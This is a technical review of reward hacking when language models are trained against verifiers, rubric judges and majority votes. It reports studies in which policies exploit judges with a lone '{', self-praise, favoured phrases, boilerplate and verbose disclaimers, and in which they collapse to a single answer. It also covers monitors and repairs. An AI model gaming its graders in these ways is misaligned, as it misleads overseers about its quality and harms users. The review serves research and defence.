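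The judge also rejects the trick some of the time, and each rejection makes it less likely. If the judge accepts a pattern with probability $f$ and the rest of the group keeps the average at about $q$, the pattern's average advantage is

$$\frac{f(1-q) - (1-f)q}{\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}} = \frac{f-q}{\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}}.$$

The sign of the average advantage depends only on whether the judge accepts the pattern more often than it accepts the policy's other answers. For "{" with $f$ = 0.63, the average advantage is about +0.96 on hard problems, where $q$ is around 0.21. On easy problems, where $q$ is around 0.64, it is −0.02 because an honest attempt is about as likely to earn the reward.

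The same formula explains the late takeovers. Once the first trick makes up most of a group, $q$ rises towards that trick's acceptance rate, and only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can grow. The formula also suggests why one of the four predictions with a blocked pattern failed. The judge accepted the predicted pattern 30 percent of the time and the starting policy's average response 26 percent of the time, so the pattern offered almost no gain.

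Some versions of GRPO skip the division by the standard deviation. Based on Lyu and colleagues' figures, this would narrow the difference between hard and easy problems only slightly, since an accepted answer would still score 0.77 to 0.81 on hard problems and 0.33 to 0.39 on easy ones. The hard and easy problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not account for the whole effect.

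### Random errors are easier to tolerate

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python exercises with three tests each, and corrupted the test results. With a set probability, they swapped all passes and failures for a whole group of 16 answers. They redrew the errors each time a problem came up. The table gives the trained model's average score late in training, measured with the uncorrupted tests.

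| Share of groups reversed | Score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 89.0% |
| 10% | 88.4% |
| 20% | 88.4% |
| 30% | 87.0% |
| 40% | 80.6% |
| 50% | 35.5% |

The algebra of GRPO explains most of this tolerance. Reversing a group turns each reward $r$ into $1-r$. The average becomes one minus the old average and the standard deviation doesn't change, so every advantage keeps its size and switches sign. If this happens with probability $p$, the expected advantage is

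$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A.$$

The factor $1-2p$ is Youden's J for a grader that accepts wrong answers and rejects correct ones at the same rate $p$, and it is positive when $p$ is below one half.

The exact tolerance for noise is uncertain because there were only 90 test problems and a few runs per setting. The 95 percent interval for the effect of 20 percent noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Answers without a code block always received a penalty, regardless of the noise, so some of the improvement may have come from learning the format rather than from better programming.

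Both sets of results can hold because the verifier errors in Plesner and colleagues' experiments did not depend on what the policy wrote. They say the experiments "do not model persistent verifier blind spots". A checker that reverses 20 percent of its verdicts at random accepts "{", which is always wrong, 20 percent of the time. If honest attempts at a hard problem succeed 17 percent of the time, the checker accepts 0.17 × 0.8 + 0.83 × 0.2 = 30 percent of them. The average advantage of "{" is therefore negative, and the policy learns to avoid it. The same holds for any error rate below one half. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier was about 98 percent accurate on the small policy's ordinary answers, yet it accepted "{" three times as often as it accepted the policy's average response to a hard problem. It is therefore less safe to train against than the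 random checker, despite being more accurate on ordinary answers.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with real language-model judges, which predicted whether each program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's true score peaked at 87.1 percent. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4 percent and then fell to 65.2 percent, while the reward from the judge kept rising. The lower peak is a loss of about 20 points, compared with about 2 from reversing 30 percent of the groups at random. Each judge was used in only one run, and the rewards were measured on training problems but the true scores on separate ones. The pattern is consistent with reward hacking, but Plesner and colleagues did not identify a particular trick behind it.

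## Open-ended answers graded against a written checklist

A request for a short story or for advice about chest pain has no answer key. If a judge gives the answer one overall score, it is hard to tell which qualities the score rewards. Rubric-based training instead splits quality into written criteria for each prompt, and a language model checks the answer against each one. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), rubrics make reinforcement learning possible where answers can't be verified, and they add detail where answers can be, since a correct final answer is only weak evidence of sound reasoning. Developers now use the method for writing, instruction following and health advice.

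A model often writes the checklist's criteria, though doctors wrote those for HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), the model receives the question and a reference answer, writes the criteria, and labels each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward as

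$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k|\,(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|},$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. A negative weight marks something the answer should avoid. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for explaining the cause of a symptom, 3 for listing treatments and 1 for advising the user to see a doctor, and has a weight of −1 for invented statistics. An answer that explains the cause, skips the treatments, recommends a doctor and invents nothing earns (5 + 1 + 1)/10 = 0.7. The sentence about seeing a doctor is worth 0.1 regardless of what the rest of the answer says.

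### A judge with a planted bias

Wang and colleagues, who split a judge's score into true quality, bias and noise, built an environment called CHERRL in which they plant the bias themselves and can therefore measure it. One judge scores each answer against the rubric from 0 to 1, which gives the clean score. A second judge checks only whether the answer has a chosen feature. The policy trains on

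$$\text{proxy reward} = \text{clean score} + 0.5\,b,$$

where $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. An answer with a clean score of 0.6 and the feature earns 1.1, more than a flawless answer without it.

They planted four biases:

- The lexical bias rewards certain words, such as "empower" in one dataset and closings with "feel free" in the other.
- The tone bias rewards blessings and reassuring closings.
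- The self-praise bias rewards claims that the answer is good or meets the user's needs.
- The format bias rewards a fixed three-part layout.

Self-praise also occurs without any planting. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work in which models wrote long self-evaluations that fooled rubric judges.

Wang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with Qwen3.5-27B as both judges. They trained the model with each bias on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a dataset of instructions with checkable constraints, for eight runs in total. To check the clean judge, two of the researchers rescored answers from 24 training steps, and their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average.

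Wang and colleagues date the onset of hacking to the first step at which two measures both reach their thresholds: the average gap between the proxy reward and the clean score, and the share of top-scoring answers that match text patterns for the feature. They smoothed both measures over five steps and tried 12 pairs of thresholds, with gaps of 0.08 to 0.12 and shares of 15 to 30 percent. They report the most common of the 12 resulting steps as the onset, and the earliest and latest as its range.

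Because the bonus is always 0 or 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means 20 percent of answers have the feature. Neither condition requires the clean score to stop rising, so the onset marks when the feature spreads, which may not be when quality starts to fall.

The table shows when hacking began in the six runs where it appeared. The last column is the trained policy's score on HealthBench or, for VerInstruct, on IFBench, a separate test of instruction following.

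| Dataset | Bias | Onset step (range) | Odds ratio | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 | 23.7 |

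Training without a planted bias raised the policy's score from 42.8 to 47.4 on HealthBench and from 31.7 to 33.3 on IFBench. The self-praise bias hurt scores the most on both datasets and left them lower than before training.

This could easily have gone unnoticed on a general benchmark. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers in pairs, the policy trained on VerInstruct with the self-praise bias scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained without a bias. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge rewards some of the same features.

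### Why some biases spread sooner

The odds ratio in the table compares how common a feature was in good answers and in other answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking had begun. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as good if its clean score was above 0.5, and divided the odds that a good answer had the feature by the odds that any other answer had it. For example, if 10 percent of the other answers contain self-praise, an odds ratio of 0.53 means that about 5.6 percent of the good ones do.

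When the ratio is above 1, the clean part of the reward already encourages the feature, because it gives higher scores to answers that contain it. When the ratio is below 1, the clean part discourages the feature, much as it did with rare phrases that accompanied wrong answers in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments. Within each dataset, features with higher ratios spread earlier.

However, six runs is a small sample, and Wang and colleagues found the opposite in some further runs. They repeated the format runs on VerInstruct and the lexical runs on HealthBench with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. At each bonus size, the format had the higher odds ratio (0.88 against 0.79, and 0.95 against 0.87) but appeared more than 180 steps later.

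The effect also looks too small to explain why self-praise took four times as long as the lexical feature to spread on VerInstruct. If half of ordinary answers are good, a ratio of 0.53 means about 35 percent of self-praising answers are good, and that difference would probably cancel only part of a 0.5 bonus. How often the policy writes the feature at the start of training probably matters too, as exposure did for the maths judges.

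The two runs without hacking were tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues think hacking didn't appear because the policy seldom wrote a blessing in reply to an instruction or a rigid three-part answer to a medical question, and that longer training might have led it to exploit these biases. They didn't test this.

After onset, most of the features spread quickly. The lexical feature on HealthBench went from 20 to 60 percent of answers in 18 steps. But the format on VerInstruct took about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 percent, and the size of the bonus made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of writing the format. When they asked Qwen3-4B directly for each feature, it produced the format only 66 percent of the time, compared with at least 95 percent for each of the other three. However, 66 percent is more than twice the 30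 percent that the policy took so long to reach, so difficulty may be only part of the explanation.

### Dating the onset from training logs

When the bias is unknown, a developer has no clean score to check, so Wang and colleagues built a language-model agent that estimates the onset of reward hacking from a run's saved prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores. The agent can read answers from any step, count phrases and run its own Python code. In successful searches, it compared early and late answers, guessed the feature and then narrowed down the steps where the feature increased sharply.

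The best version's errors totaled 120 steps over the six runs. The format run accounted for 82 of these, but the feature grew so gradually there that the estimate still fell within the range. Two estimates fell outside their ranges, by 5 and 6 steps. General-purpose coding agents given the same files had total errors of 198 to 420 steps. A simpler monitor, which judged answers from 16 sampled steps one step at a time, raised no alarm in three of the six runs.

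All six runs in the test contained hacking, so the test doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a run without it. Including the two runs without hacking would have been an obvious way to start checking this. The agent was also better at identifying when the hack appeared than what it was. For example, in the HealthBench lexical run, it blamed longer answers, although it cited the "feel free" closings as evidence.

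### Judges that give credit too easily

Mahmoud and colleagues studied judges' existing flaws. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical or science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) regraded the answers. On the untrained policy's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92 percent of each.

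Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent on medical questions and between 19 and 28 percent on science questions. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed about the same rise when trained on the medical questions with GPT-4o-mini.

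Part of that rise could have come without more hacking. As a policy runs out of real improvements, the judge's mistakes make up a larger share of new credits even if their number stays the same. But HealthBench scores suggest that the weaker judge caused harm. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the score at step 450 was 0.316. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once.

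The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. In 36 percent of the mistakes, the judge gave full credit when the answer met only part of a criterion. In 35 percent, it credited something that the answer only implied or left unsupported. In the other 29 percent, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix was almost the same.

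*MetaRubric* (2026) describes an extreme case called "vacuous credit", in which a judge gives a high score to empty assurances or generic safety advice that contain none of the required content.

A panel of frontier models is expensive to run, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled ten answers to each question, and compared the probability the policy gave those answers with and without the rubric. A small difference means the policy already answers much as it would with the rubric in its prompt.

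In all four main runs, this measure was best within 100 steps of the panel score's peak, while GPT-4o-mini's own score kept rising until the end or close to it. Developers could therefore use the measure to decide when to stop training, but it doesn't make training against a weak judge effective. On medical questions, the untrained model got a panel score of 0.75 when it could see the rubric. Without the rubric, it scored 0.25 before training with GPT-4o-mini and at most 0.38 during training.

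### Phrases that work on any question

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained policies on conversations in which an assistant might hide sensitive facts from the user. A lie detector using a model's internal activations flagged suspicious answers for a simulated expert to label, and a cheaper simulated labeller handled the rest. They trained a reward model on these labels, so the policy never trained directly on the detector's output.

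The smallest policy, Qwen3-0.6B, learned to open nearly every answer with "Unfortunately", followed by "I must inform you" or "I must disclose", before changing direction with "However". Many of these answers were truthful. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the policy had found a style that earned a high reward regardless of content. The larger Llama models showed only mild habits of this kind, such as opening with "Certainly".

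*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an optimiser that changed a model's prompt but not its weights. Wahi ran agents that reviewed contracts and other business documents. A judge compared each agent's explanations with a human reviewer's, while another model rewrote the agent's instructions to raise the pass rate. The rewritten instructions required the agent to begin every explanation with boilerplate containing terms the judge favoured. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the agent became no more precise at finding defects. This is one engineer's field report on small test suites, but it shows that a judge's preferences can shape a policy's output without changing the policy's weights.

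### What the checklist leaves out

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the final medical policy from the GPT-OSS-120B run with the untrained model, first with the rubric and then without it. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent without it.

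The panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, suggest why:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, and less than 9 percent was on errors or other things it should avoid. Listing the facts that belong in an answer is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. Training raised the share of satisfied criteria for things to include from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share for things to avoid fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. Safety disclaimers rose most, from 25.6 to 60.4 percent. The average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

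Longer answers also contained more false claims. Over the course of training, answers to the same question that met more of the "should contain" criteria tended to have more false claims, but the share of claims that were false wasn't larger. The policy may have written more with about the same error rate. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test the cause by training on a more balanced rubric.

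The panel's verdict without the rubric depends partly on its instructions, which were to count false claims and to score a shorter, fully accurate answer above a longer list with several mistakes. These instructions are reasonable for medical advice, but they favour the untrained model's shorter answers. The panel agreed fairly well with human experts on individual criteria, but no doctors compared the complete answers.

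Using a stronger judge reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. One panel member's overall rating fell by 2.26 points after medical training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. On science questions, the declines were 1.65 and 0.31, respectively. The best result came from science training with GPT-OSS-120B, but even then the trained model won only 37.6 percent of comparisons with its starting model when the panel had no rubric.

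Rewriting a judge's instructions may achieve less than replacing the judge. Wahi revised the scoring rules for a judge of code quality four times, but its exact agreement with the reference scores never rose above the original 46.3 percent. Asking the judge for its reasons before the score then raised agreement from 42.6 to 51.9 percent. That is only five more of the 54 code directories, and a model had written most of the reference scores. Zhao and colleagues found no reliable benefit when their maths judges reasoned first and voted.

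Rubrics that give more weight to things to avoid may also help. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison on HealthBench, where such items carry 22.5 percent of the weight, verdicts with and without the rubric agreed on 58.5 percent of prompts, compared with 27.8 percent for the training rubrics. The questions also differed, so the weighting may not explain all of the improvement.

*RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing a rubric's defects before training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead leaves out a random part of the rubric at every training step. This should make it harder for the policy to tailor answers to particular criteria, but it won't penalise false claims if the full rubric doesn't.

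## Models that label their own training questions by majority vote

Majority voting treats the policy's own most common answer as the correct one, so unlike verifiers and rubrics, it doesn't need a model to grade the answers. Nobody has to know the correct answer, so developers could in principle use the method on questions they can't answer themselves.

### Training on agreement

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained models this way. Each training step worked as follows:

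1. The policy wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 questions.
2. A program extracted the final answers and counted how often each one occurred. Solutions without a readable answer had no vote.
3. The most common answer became the pseudo-label for that question.
4. Each solution earned 1 if its final answer matched the pseudo-label and 0 if not, and a reinforcement-learning update made the rewarded solutions more likely.

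Voting adds almost no computation, because this kind of training already samples many solutions per question. When a question comes up again, a new vote over the updated policy's solutions replaces the old label.

Zuo and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to test questions and called it test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL). The model trains on the questions it will be tested on, without seeing their answers.

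The vote can teach a model something because it is often more accurate than a single answer. Correct solutions all reach the same answer, while wrong solutions can reach many different ones. Suppose 30 percent of solutions reach the right answer and the other 70 percent are split evenly among ten wrong answers. The right answer wins the vote with 30 percent, against 7 percent for each wrong answer. The rewards are then the same as those from a true answer key, and the model learns to produce in one attempt the answer that previously took a vote.

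Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in maths, on three sets of problems and tested it on separate competition problems. For all three sets, the model's peak accuracy was about twice its accuracy before this training. For two of the sets, the peak matched the best result from training on true answers. For the third, a set of 17,398 harder problems called DAPO, the peak was about 75 percent of the best result from training on true answers.

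*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results from running TTRL with five small models on six benchmarks. It gives accuracy at the end of training rather than peak accuracy, so a late collapse lowers the reported score. The table shows some of the results in percent.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | MMLU-Pro maths |
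|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.2 → 20.0 | 43.1 → 52.7 | 74.0 → 79.5 | 72.4 → 76.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 11.1 → 19.1 | 46.8 → 53.7 | 73.2 → 77.9 | 55.2 → 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 2.9 → 3.3 | 22.0 → 33.6 | 50.7 → 62.3 | 39.5 → 10.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 7.4 → 13.3 | 18.5 → 29.9 | 40.3 → 57.4 | 43.5 → collapsed |

TTRL raised accuracy in 23 of the 30 combinations, lowered it in 4 and collapsed in 3. The 7-billion-parameter model and the maths-specialised one improved on every benchmark. All seven failures came from general-purpose models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters.

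Voting also makes a policy's answers less varied. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by majority vote on the test questions of five maths benchmarks. On average, the accuracy of single answers rose from 27.6 to 33.2 percent, but the share of questions with at least one right answer in several attempts fell from 46.3 to 37.0 percent. (The paper reports a fall in average accuracy from 36.92 to 35.09, but those figures combine the two measures.) The policy had stopped giving some correct answers that it used to give occasionally, so later votes could not select them.

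### When the most common answer is wrong

Suppose 40 percent of a policy's solutions to a question are right, 45 percent share one wrong answer and 15 percent are scattered among other wrong answers. A typical group of 20 then has 8 right solutions, 9 with the shared wrong answer and 3 that each have a different wrong answer.

The shared wrong answer becomes the pseudo-label. The 9 solutions that reach it earn a reward of 1 and the other 11 earn 0, which under GRPO gives advantages of about +1.1 and −0.9. The vote misgrades 17 of the 20 solutions, since it accepts 9 of the 12 wrong ones and rejects all 8 right ones. Youden's J is therefore 1 − 0.75 − 1 = −0.75, and training moves the policy away from the right answer.

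Suppose each update multiplies the odds of the rewarded answer by 1.5 and shrinks the shares of the others in proportion. After one update, 55 percent of solutions give the shared wrong answer and 33 percent are right, so the wrong answer's lead has grown from 5 points to 22. It then wins each later vote more easily. The last column of the table shows the reverse case, which starts with 45 percent of solutions right and 40 percent sharing a wrong answer.

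| Updates | Average reward | Accuracy, wrong answer ahead | Accuracy, right answer ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 40% | 45% |
| 1 | 0.55 | 33% | 55% |
| 2 | 0.65 | 26% | 65% |
| 4 | 0.81 | 14% | 81% |
| 10 | 0.98 | 2% | 98% |

The average reward is the same in both cases, so a developer who watches only the reward can't tell them apart.

These calculations assume that the vote always finds the policy's most common answer. In a group of 32 solutions, the right answer would outnumber the shared wrong one by chance about 34 percent of the time. With 320 solutions, this would happen only about 16 percent of the time. Drawing more samples therefore makes the label more consistent, which in this example means it is wrong more often.

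Wang and colleagues separate these two kinds of error for questions with two possible answers. If the policy is right with probability $\rho$ and casts $m$ independent votes, the chance that the sampled majority differs from the answer the policy really favours is at most

$$e^{-2m(\rho - 1/2)^2}.$$

With 33 votes and $\rho = 0.7$, the pseudo-label is wrong at most 7 percent of the time. With $\rho = 0.3$, the policy usually gives the wrong answer, and by the same bound the label is wrong at least 93 percent of the time. Extra votes reduce sampling noise but can't correct the label when the policy's most common answer is wrong.

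Ye and colleagues found little benefit from more votes. They trained a small model with 8, 16 or 64 solutions per question, using a repair described below. The average scores over nine benchmarks were 34.4, 34.7 and 34.4 percent, respectively, while training time rose from 4.5 to 22.7 hours.

### One answer to every question

In the worked example, each question has its own wrong answer. Longer training can produce something worse, a single answer to every question.

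When Shafayat and colleagues trained on DAPO, accuracy on separate test problems at first rose about as fast as it did when training used true answers. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. At the same point, the pseudo-reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped. After 1,200 steps, the policy answered every question with a few incoherent words and a final answer of 1. When asked how many perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5, for example, it wrote "espionage—" and then 1. The correct answer is 8.

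This behaviour maximises the reward because if every solution ends in 1, the majority answer is 1 and every solution matches it. The larger Qwen3-14B-Base also collapsed on DAPO.

A model trained this way can still write correct reasoning when its final answers are wrong. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions, using the majority answer as the label. Accuracy improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. At step 846, on a question about how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 g of water to get a given concentration, the policy correctly worked out 68.4 g and then gave 0 as its final answer. On a physics question, it derived the correct formula for a wheel's maximum speed and again answered 0. Both solutions earned the full reward because all the other solutions to the same question also gave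 0.

Ye and colleagues followed a collapse in more detail while training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 7,500 maths problems. The average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996, while accuracy fell from 44.0 to 2.4 percent. The reward can exceed 1 because it includes a bonus for putting the answer in a readable format. By the last 50 steps, almost every answer was 1. The correct answer is 1 for about 2.4 percent of the problems, so a model that always answered 1 would have about the same accuracy.

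Training on a small set of test questions may stop before it gets this far. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the policy settled on one answer per problem and accuracy stayed high. They suggest that once all the solutions to each problem agree, every advantage is zero and the policy stops updating. On a large set, the policy keeps encountering new questions on which its solutions disagree, so training continues to reward any shortcut to agreement.

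Training on a small set can still fail if the votes start out wrong. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, where its initial accuracy was 0.8 percent. The pseudo-labels were almost all wrong throughout training. The model still converged on nearly the same answer in all its solutions to each problem, and its accuracy fell to zero.

### Why this isn't random label noise

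In majority voting, label errors favour whatever answer the policy already tends to give. Training makes that answer more common, and the next set of labels then favours it more strongly. Random label errors, like those in Plesner and colleagues' experiments, would not produce this pattern, because they don't favour any particular output.

Ye and colleagues explain that this feedback can spread between questions because the same network parameters produce every final answer. Suppose "1" wins the vote on a few hard problems where the policy is mostly guessing. The update raises the probability of "1" on those problems and, to some extent, on all the others. That answer then wins more votes, which raises its probability further. Once "1" dominates, the rare solution with a different answer receives less reward than the rest, so training makes it less likely. Ye and colleagues use a simplified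 model of the network to show that collapse is a stable end point, but they do not show that every run reaches it.

Measurements from the training runs support the explanation. Under majority voting, the policy's KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply on the words of the final answer and much more slowly on the reasoning. The answers also converged on a single number, which independent label errors would give no reason to expect.

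Another experiment by Rahman and colleagues helps separate the effect of biased labels from the effect of labels that change with the policy. They collected 96 solutions per question, found the model's most common wrong answer, and replaced the true answer with it on part of the training set. The labels then stayed fixed. On maths and science, Qwen models still improved with up to 70 percent of the labels wrong. A Llama model on the same subjects, and a Qwen model on graph puzzles, did noticeably worse once half the labels were wrong.

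These fixed labels included the model's own mistakes, as majority-vote labels do. But a policy that answered 1 to every question would have earned a reward only where the fixed label was 1. With majority voting, it earns a reward on every question, because its own answers determine the labels. That probably explains why the Qwen models could tolerate so many wrong fixed labels but still collapse under majority voting.

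### Stopping early and fixing the labels

The simplest repair is to stop training before the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1 percent of DAPO, about 170 questions with true answers, and chose the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on them. Accuracy on the other test sets was also close to its best at that checkpoint. This method requires some questions that have known answers and are similar enough to the rest. If nobody can solve the training problems, developers would have to measure accuracy on easier ones and hope that it collapses at the same time. Early stopping also doesn't remove the cause of the collapse, so it limits how much the policy can learn.

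Keeping the labels fixed breaks the feedback loop. Shafayat and colleagues had the starting model vote once on every question and then trained on the saved results. Training was much more stable than with labels that changed at every step, and performance was about as good. But this approach relies on the starting model's majority answer usually being right, and any mistakes remain in the labels.

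### Checking votes with tools

A tool can provide evidence that doesn't depend on how many solutions agree. For example, a policy can write a short program for each solution and give an answer more weight if running the program produces the same result. In the earlier group of 20, 8 solutions are right and 9 share a wrong answer. If programs confirm 4 of the right solutions and 1 of the wrong ones, and a confirmed answer gets two votes, the right answer wins by 12 to 10.

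Shafayat and colleagues cite a related method, *Absolute Zero* (2025), in which a model writes its own coding problems and a program checks its solutions by running them.

The check only helps if the program represents the question correctly. If the policy misreads a word problem and multiplies two numbers it should add, both in its answer and in its program, the tool will compute the product correctly, confirm the wrong answer, and give it extra votes.

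### Filtering uncertain labels

Developers can also leave out questions on which the vote is close. Shafayat and colleagues kept only the third of the DAPO questions on which the starting model's solutions agreed most. The policy then trained for three passes through the data without collapsing, and reached about the same accuracy as a policy trained with true answers on the full set. The average pseudo-reward quickly rose to about 0.9, so a shortcut could gain little more reward. They note that a collapse could still occur with longer training.

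Filtering would remove the question in the worked example, where the leading answer had only 45 percent of the votes, but it would keep a question on which 90 percent of solutions shared the same misconception. The method therefore depends on widely shared answers usually being right. It also discards the hard questions, from which a model has the most to learn.

Wang and colleagues keep the uncertain questions but make their influence smaller. Their policy learns from pairs of solutions, one that matches the pseudo-label and one that doesn't. Let $\nu$ be the probability that the current policy assigns to the ordering the label implies. Each pair gets a weight proportional to

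$$\nu^{1/\beta}, \qquad \beta = 2 \times \text{share of votes for the leading answer}.$$

Pairs whose order under the policy already matches the label have a high $\nu$ and cause only small changes, in proportion to $1-\nu$. A close vote shifts weight towards these pairs. Suppose a question has two pairs, with $\nu = 0.8$ and $\nu = 0.4$. If the vote is nearly unanimous, they get weights of 59 and 41 percent, and the weighted average of $1-\nu$ is 0.37. If the leading answer has only a quarter of the votes, the weights are 80 and 20 percent, and the average drops to 0.28.

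On AMC problems, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 45.8 percent with this rule and 42.0 percent when $\beta$ was the same for every question. On MATH-500, the difference was only 1 point. Wang and colleagues report that their full method matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 cases, but every method collapsed in two of those 24. Both were on AIME 2025, where the votes were presumably wrong too often for caution about close votes to help. They say that a wrong but decisive majority generally can't be identified without outside information.

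### Masking the answer

Ye and colleagues still calculate the reward from the final answers, but they leave the words inside the answer box out of the update. Training can therefore make the reasoning that led to a popular answer more likely, but it can't directly raise the probability of writing "1" at the end.

They also replace the all-or-nothing reward with the share of solutions that gave the same answer. In the group of 20, the shared wrong answer then gets a reward of 0.45, the right answer 0.40 and each of the other three 0.05. The average reward is 0.37, so the right solutions get an advantage of about +0.2 instead of −0.9, but solutions with the shared wrong answer still get the largest advantage, about +0.6.

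The policy also compares pairs of its own solutions and gives a short final answer after each comparison. These answers count as extra votes and take much less compute to generate than full solutions.

Masking prevented the collapse in the experiments. The clearest comparison used Qwen3-14B-Base, the largest model in the study. With ordinary majority voting, its accuracy on 5,000 maths problems rose from 76.3 to 79.8 percent and then fell to 75.1. With the full masking method, it rose from 76.4 to 80.6 percent and ended at 80.3. When Ye and colleagues trained a smaller model without the mask but with the method's other changes, the collapse returned.

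The mask doesn't have to be complete. Training stayed stable when the answer words received a quarter of the usual update. At half the usual update, accuracy gradually declined, and at three quarters it quickly collapsed.

Grading the reasoning with another model did not make up for the lack of true answers. Ye and colleagues trained the same small policy on scores from three reward models that assess reasoning, and its accuracy fell from about 53 percent to between 0 and 2.2 percent within 40 steps.

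The paper's proof shows that masking stops the reward from acting directly on the answer words, and that changing a whole chain of reasoning increases KL divergence more than changing a short answer does. It doesn't prove the paper's claim that masking forces a policy to improve its reasoning, because reasoning that leads to a popular wrong answer still earns a higher reward than reasoning that leads to an unpopular right one. Masking therefore depends on sound reasoning usually leading to the majority answer once the shortcut is gone.

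Ye and colleagues offer some evidence that a model can learn to solve questions that it gets wrong at first. They followed 3,795 questions on which none of the model's first eight solutions was right. By the end of training, the model had solved about 65 percent of them at least once, but it had made many attempts, so some of these successes would have come from repeated guessing.

### Starting from a better model

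Whether majority voting works also depends on what a model learned beforehand. Rahman and colleagues found that it worked only for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra training on mathematical text, while the other models failed or collapsed.

Rahman and colleagues then prepared a Llama model by training it on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, followed by written-out reasoning for 43,500 problems. Training on majority-vote labels then improved its accuracy on separate problems, but not when the preparation used only the final solutions to the same 43,500 problems.

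The preparation probably helped by making the final answer depend more on the reasoning. But the researchers had kept only reasoning with correct final answers, so the method again relied on an answer key, this time at an earlier stage of training.

### Scores that rise without good labels

Majority voting often raises accuracy, but this does not prove that the pseudo-labels were mostly right. Shao and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that even random rewards, which contain no information about the correct answer, raised some models' scores. Rahman and colleagues summarise the result as random or incorrect rewards sometimes matching the performance of true ones, although methods that work for one family of models often fail for another.

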